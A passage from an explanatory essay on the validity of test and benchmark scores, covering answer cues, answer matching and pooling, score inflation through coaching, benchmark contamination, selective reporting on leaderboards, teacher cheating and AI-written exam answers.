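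The unadjusted figures include lucky guesses, so Chandak and colleagues go too far in calling them a lower bound on the share of items that a model can solve without the question. On MMLU, the adjusted 19% is a better estimate of the share of answers the model got from the options. Without training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options, so the table measures how much information the options contain, which may be more than a model normally uses.

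### Whether models use the cues

A model that can answer without seeing the question may still use the question when it is given, just as a student who could guess the answer from the options may still read the question and work it out.

*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tests whether models rely on the options alone, using pairs of questions with the same two options. For example, "What dries wet clothes?" and "What fills a puddle?" could both have the options "the sun" and "the rain". Each option is right for one of the questions, so a model that uses only the options gets one of the two right on average.

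They searched 7,611 existing commonsense questions for pairs in which each question's right answer was a wrong option for the other. This produced 820 questions. They gave 12 models the full questions and compared the models' ranking with their ranking on the original set. Only about three or four of the 66 possible pairs of models changed order, depending on how many worked examples were in the prompt, so no model had owed its high rank mainly to answer cues.

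This result is reassuring about rankings but says less about the scores themselves. If cues had added ten points to every model's score, the order would have stayed the same. An evaluator who can't rule this out can use options-only accuracy in place of the guessing floor. For a model that scores 90% on MMLU, replacing 25% with 39% lowers the adjusted score from 87% to 84%:

(0.90 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.84

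For a model that scores 50%, allowing for cues lowers the adjusted score from 33% to 18%. So on a benchmark like MMLU, cues are unlikely to explain a very high score, but they could account for much of a mediocre one. The calculation assumes that cues are equally common among the items a model could answer without cues or guessing and those it couldn't.

Answering from the options alone can also require knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 newer models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning in writing first improved accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the models also had the question.

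The researchers read 180 of these written explanations for ARC. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. Inferred questions matched the real ones 83% of the time when the model chose the right option and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

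A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The researchers checked, among other things, that the explanations mentioned cues they had planted, but they treat the explanations only as weak evidence. They also could not rule out that a model had seen a question before and remembered it.

Whether reconstructing the question from the options counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model sees only the options Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Nice. It may infer that the question is about the capital of France and choose Paris, which takes some geography and a sense of what examiners usually ask. If the real question is about France's largest port, the same reasoning gives the wrong answer. Answering correctly without seeing the question can show relevant knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model can answer the question as written.

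### Checking how items are written

Teachers have long had rules for avoiding answer cues. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 benchmarks against 19 of these rules, such as making every wrong option plausible and keeping the grammar consistent. Every HellaSwag item checked broke at least two rules. Items from student examinations had far fewer flaws than items written by paid online workers or language models.

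*BenchMarker* also looks for shortcuts, using a stricter definition than options-only accuracy. It flags an item if at least two of three models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% met the stricter definition. *BenchMarker* concludes that options-only accuracy greatly overstates the problem.

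The true share for TruthfulQA is probably higher than 6%. Its options are often whole sentences that repeat the subject of the question, so a model can easily infer the question but still choose an answer by looking for the odd one out. The researchers also found 47% of the questions online, so the models may have remembered some of them.

Ten models averaged about 77% both on items with a flagged shortcut and on the rest, which is further evidence that models given the full item rarely depend on shortcuts. They did worse on badly written items, averaging 75% on items that broke two or more writing rules and 83% on the others. On these benchmarks, bad writing seems to add more irrelevant difficulty than irrelevant easiness, although the two groups of items may also have differed in other ways.

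The automatic checks are imperfect. The best single model agreed with human reviewers on 82% of judgments about writing flaws in the benchmarks, but a checker that never found a flaw would have agreed on 74%. Repairs can also introduce new problems. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of items in which an option marked wrong is correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one item about how much an atomic number changes, the correct answer is "zero", but "does not change" is marked wrong. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to fix TruthfulQA items, the share with two or more flaws fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new flaw.

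### Asking for the answer without options

A more thorough remedy is to remove the options. In *answer matching*, a model answers the question in its own words, and a second model compares that answer with a reference answer. The second model only has to judge whether the two mean the same thing, not solve the problem, and even a small model can often do this.

Chandak and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems for which a program can check whether two answers are equivalent. They measured how well each grading method agreed with the program, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A very small model that compared replies with a reference answer scored 0.97. A much larger model that judged replies without a reference answer scored 0.72, and ordinary multiple-choice marking scored 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple-choice marking disagreed with the program, it gave credit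 for a problem that the tested model had got wrong without options.

They also compared matching with human marking on two benchmarks of academic questions, and found that recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On one of these, GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the best model scored 60%. Answer cues don't account for all of such a fall. If a model drops from 80% to 60% on four-option questions, about 7 of the 20 points disappear because it can no longer guess. Options can also help legitimately, for instance when a student sees that none matches their calculation and looks for the mistake.

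Answer matching costs no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they are given options. The bigger drawback is that many questions can't be used, either because they make sense only with their options, such as "Which of these is a mammal?", or because they have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions, and a larger share of those left were in science and mathematics. They did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague reply or one that lists several answers.

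### Pooling the options of several questions

Eltahir and colleagues keep the options but make them harder to eliminate, with a method called *answer pooling*. They shuffle all the options from several questions about the same passage, picture or topic into one list. The model must then match each question with its answer, using each option only once.

Suppose a test on a shipwreck story has two questions. The first is who first saw the rocks, and the options are the cook, the captain and a passenger. The second is who gave the order to turn, and the options are the first mate, the lookout and the engineer. A reader who remembers that the captain was asleep and the passenger was below deck can choose the cook by elimination. If both questions share all six options, the reader also has to consider the other three people.

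With *N* questions and *M* options in the pool, a blind guesser has *M* choices for the first question, *M* − 1 for the second and so on. The chance of getting the whole group right is therefore

(*M* − *N*)! / *M*!

In the shipwreck example, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is 4!/6!, or 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 9 when the questions are separate. For five four-option questions, it falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million, and the chance of guessing any one answer correctly falls from 25% to 5%.

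A model that recognises the right answer should do equally well in both formats, as long as no other option in the pool also answers the question. Eltahir and colleagues therefore call the drop in accuracy the *elimination credit*, meaning marks that the model earned by ruling out a question's own wrong options. They tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, and every model did worse with pooled options. These are some of the results for QuALITY, after they had removed the questions that models could answer without the passage:

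| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Elimination credit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 78.7% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 |

Weaker models generally lost more, so the gap between the best and worst of the 11 models tested on QuALITY grew from 25 points to 46. Some models also changed rank. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored higher than Gemma 3 12B on multiple choice but lower on the pooled version.

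The drop in scores with pooling depends on plausible wrong answers in the list, not just on the list's length or the task's complexity. Eltahir and colleagues tested this by keeping the questions and the length of the list but replacing every wrong option with the right answer to a question from another group. Five models averaged 75.8% on multiple choice, 59.6% with ordinary pooling and 84.2% with these unrelated options.

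"Elimination credit" is still a slightly misleading name, because part of the drop comes from the lower guessing floor. If Qwen2.5-7B guessed blindly whenever it couldn't answer a question, lowering the floor from 25% to 5% would account for about 8 of the 24 points it lost. Some of the rest may come from plausible new wrong options, since a model that is fairly confident in an answer over three alternatives may reasonably be less confident when there are 19.

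Pooling works only for benchmarks with several questions on the same material, and it can create items with two right answers. Three models checked the QuALITY questions and found a second possible answer for 7.5% of them. Larger groups look much harder partly because a model must get more questions right. When the groups grew from three questions to six, the share that Qwen3-32B got entirely right fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy on single questions fell only from 70% to 64%.

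The method also leaves some answer cues in place. On QuALITY, depending on the model, 82% to 97% of choices came from the question's own four options, compared with 20% expected by chance. A model that can identify those four options can still pick the longest one.

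## Coaching, leaked questions and selective reporting

Test-takers can use answer cues that item writers leave by accident, without any preparation. Schools, students and AI companies also deliberately prepare for particular tests. When preparation raises a score by more than it raises the competence the score is meant to measure, the excess is called *score inflation*.

### Teaching the sample instead of the subject

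A test covers only a sample of a subject. Suppose a mathematics syllabus has 200 topics and the final test covers 40 of them. A student who has mastered half the syllabus should score about 50%, as long as nobody can predict which topics will come up. Now suppose the test covers the same 40 topics every year, and a teacher notices and drills the student on all of them. The student's score rises from 50% to 100%, but the student now knows only 120 of the 200 topics, or 60% of the syllabus. Knowledge of the syllabus has risen by only 10 percentage points, so the other 40 points of the score gain are inflation.

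If a share *s* of the syllabus predictably appears on the test, then

inflation = (1 − *s*) × (gain on tested topics − gain on untested topics)

In the example, this is 0.8 × (50 − 0) = 40 points. If the drilling takes so much time that the student forgets 20 of the untested topics, mastery of the syllabus falls back to 50%, and the whole 50-point gain is inflation. If the lessons improve tested and untested topics equally, there is no inflation.

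In the 1970s Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. This is known as *Campbell's law*. One of his examples was a teaching programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be valuable when teachers were aiming at general competence.

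*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies forms of test preparation by their likely effect on the validity of score gains. Extra lessons, harder work and better teaching raise competence, so the gains they produce are real.

*Reallocation* means moving teaching time towards tested content, and its effect depends on what the teacher drops. A teacher who drops Roman numerals to spend a week on fractions probably improves the pupils' mathematics. If the teacher drops geometry because the test never includes it, the score becomes a worse guide to how much mathematics the pupils know.

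*Coaching*, in the narrow sense, means drilling the details of particular items. If a test always shows fractions as shaded slices of a circle, pupils can learn to count slices and get every item right without being able to place 3/8 on a number line. They have practised a topic on the syllabus, but have learned it only in the form the test uses.

### A familiar test and an unfamiliar one

In 1988 John Cannell reported that almost every American state described its pupils as above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. It could be partly explained by old norms, because publishers compared new pupils with a sample tested years earlier. To find out whether preparation also contributed, researchers needed to give pupils a test they had not been prepared for.

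Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) did this in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* with third-graders in a large, poor urban district. The district used a commercial test, called Test C in the study, until 1986 and then switched to Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The mathematics scores below are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, the national midpoint at the time of testing.

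| Year | Test | Median school's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, last year of use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, first year of use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, fourth year of use | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district replaced Test C with Test B, and recovered as teachers got used to the new test. The district's figures for 1987 to 1990 showed rapid improvement, but pupils who took Test C in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. When the researchers used newer norms for Test C, to match those of Test B, pupils in 1990 scored about six months lower on Test C than on Test B. In five of the 36 schools, they scored at least a full year lower.

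Pupils making less effort on a test that didn't count is unlikely to explain the gap. To check this, the researchers gave another sample a parallel form of Test B, with different items but the same format, and those scores were within one month of the official ones. The result also suggests that teachers had taught what was common to every form of Test B, not just the exact questions on the official form.

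The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions. Such questions are harder for most pupils, so the researchers used two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. After this adjustment, pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics on the new test than on Test B, and 7 points lower in reading.

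The evidence on reading was weaker. Scores on Test C had fallen by about four months since 1986, as in mathematics, but the median school did about equally well on Tests B and C in 1990. Reading scores on Test B had never recovered after the switch, so there was less of a gain that could have been inflated.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, calls the evidence for score inflation "less than abundant" and objects that neither the district nor the tests in the 1991 study are identified. The critique is right that outsiders can't check the findings. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared political damage, and one district withdrew weeks before testing. Later studies of named states answer part of the objection.

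### State gains and national gains

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students, and the results have no direct consequences for their teachers or schools. If a state's students have learned more mathematics, scores should rise on both NAEP and the state's own test, although the two tests don't cover exactly the same content.

*The Validity of Gains in Scores* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) examined how much of a large rise in scores on Kentucky's state test represented real learning. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while NAEP scores did not improve. In mathematics, gains on the state test were about four times as large as gains on NAEP.

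Texas drew even more attention because people credited its testing programme with a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the state test with NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic students gained more on the state test, up to 0.49, but students of colour as a group gained only 0.15 on NAEP. The gap between white and black students shrank on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP.

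Texan students did appear to learn some mathematics. Their fourth-grade NAEP scores in the subject rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over four years, well above the national gain. Klein and colleagues couldn't identify what caused the differences between the tests, but coaching is a plausible explanation because Texas published its questions after each test and used very similar ones the next year.

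In a separate study of about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools, the state mathematics test correlated at 0.81 with the state reading test but only 0.46 with another mathematics test. Sharing a testing programme mattered more than sharing a subject, a pattern Campbell and Fiske had described. For school averages, the correlation between the two mathematics tests was 0.02, so a parent comparing these schools by state mathematics score would have learned almost nothing about how they did on the other test. The schools were not a representative sample.

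More recent evidence suggests that inflation is usually smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state and NAEP trends across the country from 2009 to 2024. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years, compared with about 0.08 in two earlier studies. Over ten years, a difference of 0.05 would add up to 0.25, enough to make a student at the 50th percentile seem to be at the 60th. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what the tests cover rather than inflation.

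Evidence that a test was valid before anyone had a reason to prepare for it is therefore not enough to show that it is still valid afterwards. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) credits Koretz and Hamilton with showing this for school accountability. In Kane's terms, the inference from the tested items to the wider subject may have been sound when the test was new but become unsound once teachers learned what to expect.

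### Putting audit items inside the test

A comparison with NAEP is useful only when NAEP covers the right subject, grade and year, and NAEP can't provide results for a single school. Students may also be less motivated to do well on a separate test. Koretz therefore proposed putting *audit items* inside the main test. They cover the same content as ordinary items but avoid the features that coaching relies on. If the ordinary items always show fractions as slices of a circle, an audit item might use a number line.

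Suppose a school averages 80% on ordinary items and 62% on audit items. The 18-point gap could just mean the audit items are harder. If schools with no pressure to raise scores average 70% and 66% on the same two sets, about 4 points of the gap come from difficulty, and the other 14 suggest score inflation.

Students don't know which items are audit items and which are ordinary ones, so they should try equally hard on both. Koretz and others tested audit items on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier research had found score inflation. The items worked as expected in many of the trials, and the gap between scores on the two kinds of item was associated with factors linked to test preparation. The designs probably understated inflation, for instance because an audit item may still share some predictable features with the ordinary ones. Examiners also have to keep writing new audit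 items, since teachers can coach students for an unusual format once it becomes common.

### Test items in the training data

AI companies can coach a model by training it on tasks like those in a benchmark. A model can also learn the benchmark itself, with nobody intending it to, because training data includes much of the public internet. Test items or their answers appearing in that data is called *contamination*. The model may have seen a question with its answer, a translation of it, or a forum discussion of how to solve it. Learning to predict any of these makes it more likely to produce the right answer later, though one appearance among trillions of words may have little effect. (Finding the answer online during the test is a different problem.)

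The usual check is to search the training data for long strings of words that also appear in the test. This finds copies but misses paraphrases. For example, a test might include this invented item:

*A baker makes 48 rolls and sells three-quarters of them before noon. How many are left?*

A web page might contain this one:

*By midday a shop had sold 3/4 of its 48 buns, so 12 remained.*

A paraphrased test question can give away the answer even if it shares no long string of words with the original. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on paraphrased benchmark items. It scored about as well as GPT-4, then the leading model, and the usual search for matching strings did not detect the contamination. Searching for similar meanings catches more paraphrases but also flags harmless problems of the same type. Outsiders usually can't run either search, because companies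 seldom publish their training data.

Another approach is to check whether models do better on familiar items. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two sets of programming problems. Models performed 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to the training data than on the least similar ones. Contamination probably explains some of this gap, but common problems may also be easier, so the whole gap can't be counted as inflation.

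The best comparison uses new items that are as hard as the old ones. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, which they kept private and matched to the originals on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved them.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, as would be expected if they had partly memorised those problems. But many of the best models did about as well on both tests, and every model could solve many problems it had never seen. Contamination had inflated some scores but did not account for most of the models' ability to solve the problems. Changing the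 names or numbers in known questions takes less work than writing new ones, but the original solution method still works.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

A more recent case is SWE-bench, a programming test for AI models. The model receives a problem report from a public software project and the project's code from before anyone fixed the problem. It writes a fix, and a program checks the fix with tests the model hasn't seen. Many of the original tasks were flawed, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and in August 2024 released 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers soon reported scores on it when they released nearly every major new model.

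OpenAI stopped reporting these scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, flawed tests and contamination. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned.
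- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The audit covered tasks that were difficult for o3, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, leaving little room for honest improvement.

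Flawed tests should lower scores, but contamination can help a model pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. This detail helped it meet a requirement that a skilled programmer would probably have missed from the task description alone.

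OpenAI doesn't show that all 31 successes depended on such knowledge, but if they did, they would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, slightly more than the field's gain over the previous six months.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task, using up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task and its official fix when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Because GPT-5 had access to the official fixes and could have given hints, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

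This is strong evidence that the models had seen at least some of the tasks. It is much weaker evidence of how many points exposure added, because a model can remember a fix that it could also have worked out. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. This is a reason for an independent audit, but OpenAI also published evidence against its own model.

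OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination. The best score there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the public version were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. It could have remembered the solutions, guessed unstated requirements, or passed tests that were too lenient.

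Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it published the SWE-bench Pro score with a warning about memorisation, and that Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.7's score with a similar footnote. He wants every published score to come with the results of an audit and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. He also criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task, because nobody else can calculate the second score without those verdicts.

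### Publishing the best of many versions

Selective reporting can inflate a score even without coaching or contamination. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, all of which would average 70% over endless equivalent tests. Each measured score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The company publishes only the highest score.

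The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the published score averages

70 + 1.54 × 2 = 73.1%

Each individual measurement is fair, but the published one is about 3 points too high. The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions:

| Versions tested | Average inflation with a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 4.0 |
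| 100 | 5.0 |

Now suppose a rival company has a better model, with a true accuracy of 71%, and tests it once. The first company's published score will be higher about 81% of the time. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many versions the first company tested. The simplest remedy is to choose a version on one set of items and report its score on another, which would bring the average published score back to 70%.

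In practice versions differ, and choosing the best one is a sensible way to develop a model. If true accuracy among the ten versions also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4.4 points above the average version's true accuracy, with half of that lead due to better accuracy and half to luck. The inflation is also smaller when all versions answer the same items, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores without affecting which one comes first.

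In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued that selective reporting had distorted the ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates ratings from these votes, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. Singh's group found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The group also submitted the same model twice under different names, and its two ratings differed by 17 points. A developer could benefit from such chance differences by testing many versions and publishing only the highest rating.

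They also found evidence of something like coaching. Companies with many models on the site received far more of its data, with Google and OpenAI each getting about a fifth. When they trained a model on a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, the collection of academic questions, did not improve. The model learned to produce replies that did well in that kind of comparison, which may be useful to people who want such replies but is poor evidence of broader knowledge.

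The site's operators replied that any developer could test unreleased models and that the site had published this policy in 2024. They objected that a simulation in the paper treated versions as equally good, when real versions differ and the tests help developers find the one people prefer. They also argued that new votes after a model's release would correct an initial score that was too high by luck.

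Both points have some merit. If luck inflates a rating based on 3,000 votes and the site then collects another 9,000 fair ones, only a quarter of the inflation remains. But later votes can correct the rating only if the public gets the version that was tested. Meta had advertised the rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

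### When the ranking survives

People often only need to know which of two models is better. As with answer cues, preparation that helps every model equally doesn't change the ranking.

The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition programs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old photographs corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones.

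If repeated selection on the old test had caused the drop in scores, the newest programs should have gained least on the new photographs, but they did not. Recht's group concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to noise in the procedure for matching the two sets' difficulty, leaving about 3.6 points unexplained.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, sees rankings as their main contribution to science. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. A researcher can still tell from two inflated scores whether a new training method beats an old one, as long as both scores are inflated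 by the same amount.

That condition is harder to meet with language models, because companies train them on different data and prepare them for benchmarks to different degrees. Hardt and his colleagues proposed giving every model the same practice on a benchmark's type of task before testing it. In their experiments, this made rankings from different benchmarks agree much better. The method compares how well models can do after practice, which is more useful to a company that plans to train a model further than to somebody who wants to use it as it is.

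Rankings are also unreliable when scores are close together. The analysis of 60 benchmarks cited by Ulurmak and Kurban put 14 of them in its worst category for how tightly the best models' scores were bunched. A half-point lead on such a benchmark could easily come from luck or a few leaked items.

The school studies gave mixed results on whether different tests rank states or schools similarly. Reardon and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between trends in state test and NAEP scores after allowing for measurement error, so states that improved more on one tended to improve more on the other. But among the 20 Texas schools, average scores on the two mathematics tests were almost unrelated. This could be because schools under more pressure coached their students more intensively.

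A stable ranking therefore supports choosing between models, or between training methods, when the models were prepared similarly and the gap is larger than the measurement error. It does not support claims about the level of a score, such as that a model can fix 80% of software problems or has reached a pass mark set for human candidates. OpenAI says it uses evaluations in deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Those decisions depend on what a model can do, not only on whether it is better than the previous one.

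## Scores earned by outside help or by exploiting the grader

Coached students, and models that have memorised leaked questions, still produce their own answers. In other cases somebody else produces the answers, or the grader accepts work that nobody did. One formula covers both. If a test-taker can do a share *r* of the tasks, and gets a share *e* of the rest accepted without being able to do them, then

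score = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *e*

This is the know-or-guess model with *e* in place of 1/*k*. If *e* is 0.5, someone who can do 60% of the tasks scores 80%. An examiner can read 1/*k* off the question paper but has to investigate to find *e*.

### Teachers who changed pupils' answers

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who had altered answer sheets or given pupils the answers. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a yearly multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, but not the answer sheets, so they could not check for erasures and relied on two other signals.

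The first is a rise in scores that does not last. Pupils in one suspected class gained 1.7 grade equivalents in a year and then, on average, fell back. A typical class gains about one each year. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class's gain from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest) and calculated

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class whose gain ranks at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71, close to the maximum of 2. If an excellent teacher produces the same first-year gain and the pupils make average progress the next year, the class gets only 1.15.

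The second signal is a suspicious pattern of answers, which combines four measures:

- a block of identical answers that these particular pupils were unlikely to give
- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- similarity concentrated on certain questions
- success on hard questions combined with failure on easy ones, compared with other pupils who got the same score

Either signal can arise by chance, but in ordinary classes the two are almost unrelated. Jacob and Levitt measured how often large score swings occurred in moderately suspicious classes and projected the trend to the most suspicious ones. They attributed any excess over this projection to cheating. For example, if the projection predicts large swings in 6 of the 100 most suspicious classes and 26 have them, about 20 classes probably cheated. The method estimates the number of cheating classes but doesn't establish which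 of the 26 they were.

They estimated that 1.1% to 2.1% of classes cheated on any one test, and 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests in a year. The true figures are probably higher. When they altered real data to simulate a teacher correcting three answers for a quarter of the class, their method detected only 4% of cases. With six answers corrected for half the class, it detected fewer than 60%. They also didn't count teachers who seemed to have filled in students' blank answers with a single letter, which could only raise scores because the test had no penalty for wrong answers.

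The best evidence that the method detects cheating comes from a spring 2002 retest described in Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. The researchers retested 117 classes, 76 of them suspected of cheating, in conditions that prevented it. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while the classes that nobody suspected kept their gains. Incentives also affected cheating, which rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in the others after the district attached more importance to the tests in 1996.

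### Examination answers written by AI

Students can now have AI write their exam answers instead of relying on a dishonest teacher. In summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted 63 answers written by GPT-4 to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading, using accounts for 33 invented students (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They left the text almost unedited, and the markers did not know about the experiment.

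Markers raised concerns about four of the 63 AI submissions, leaving 94% unflagged. On average, the AI's grades were about half a classification boundary (roughly 5 percentage points) higher than the real students'. Only 16% of student submissions beat the AI's median grade on the same module. The exception was a final-year module with only three AI submissions, on which the AI did worse than most students.

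These results make a high mark in such an examination hard to interpret. Suppose one student in five submits an AI's answer, half of those answers beat the AI's median grade, and 16% of honest answers do. Then about 44% of the answers above that grade come from the AI:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.16) = 0.44

Some of the real students may also have used AI, so 16% may not be the right figure for honest work. A low rate of flagging does not by itself show that markers cannot tell the difference, since they may have had suspicions they thought too weak to report, although an examination board can act only on what they report.

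Supervised exams would solve most of the problem, though not for coursework. Scarfe and colleagues expect AI use to become harder to detect and argue that assessments will eventually have to include AI.

### Good practice scores, worse exam results

Outside help can also reduce the competence that a score is supposed to show. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They assigned whole classes at random to practise mathematics with their books, with an ordinary GPT-4 chat program, or with a version that had the solutions and gave hints instead of answers. Everyone then took an exam without help, on problems much like those they had just practised. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives these scores, adjusted for differences such as pupils' previous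 grades:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 chat | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 with hints only | 64.5% | 31.7% |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the three groups wrongly. Compared with books alone, the chat program raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The hints more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores.

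Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils learned less mainly because they used the chat program as a crutch. Their most common message to it was a request for the answer. The program's mistakes could also have harmed learning, since it got the practice problems right only 51% of the time, but pupils did not clearly lose more marks later on the problems where it made more mistakes in reasoning. The pupils in the chat group did not notice that they had learned less.

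The exam came directly after the practice, so the experiment does not show how long the harm lasts. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students are using AI to skip the thinking that produces learning, but cautions that no single study establishes how common this is.

### The AI floor

Some employers want to test people with an AI at hand, because that is how they will work. The danger is that a candidate pastes in the task and submits whatever comes back. Peh and colleagues call this a *cheap strategy*, meaning one that takes little effort and none of the skill under test. Other cheap strategies include pasting the task in pieces and making mechanical edits to the reply. The *AI floor* of an item is the success rate of the best cheap strategy:

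*c* = highest probability that any cheap strategy passes the item

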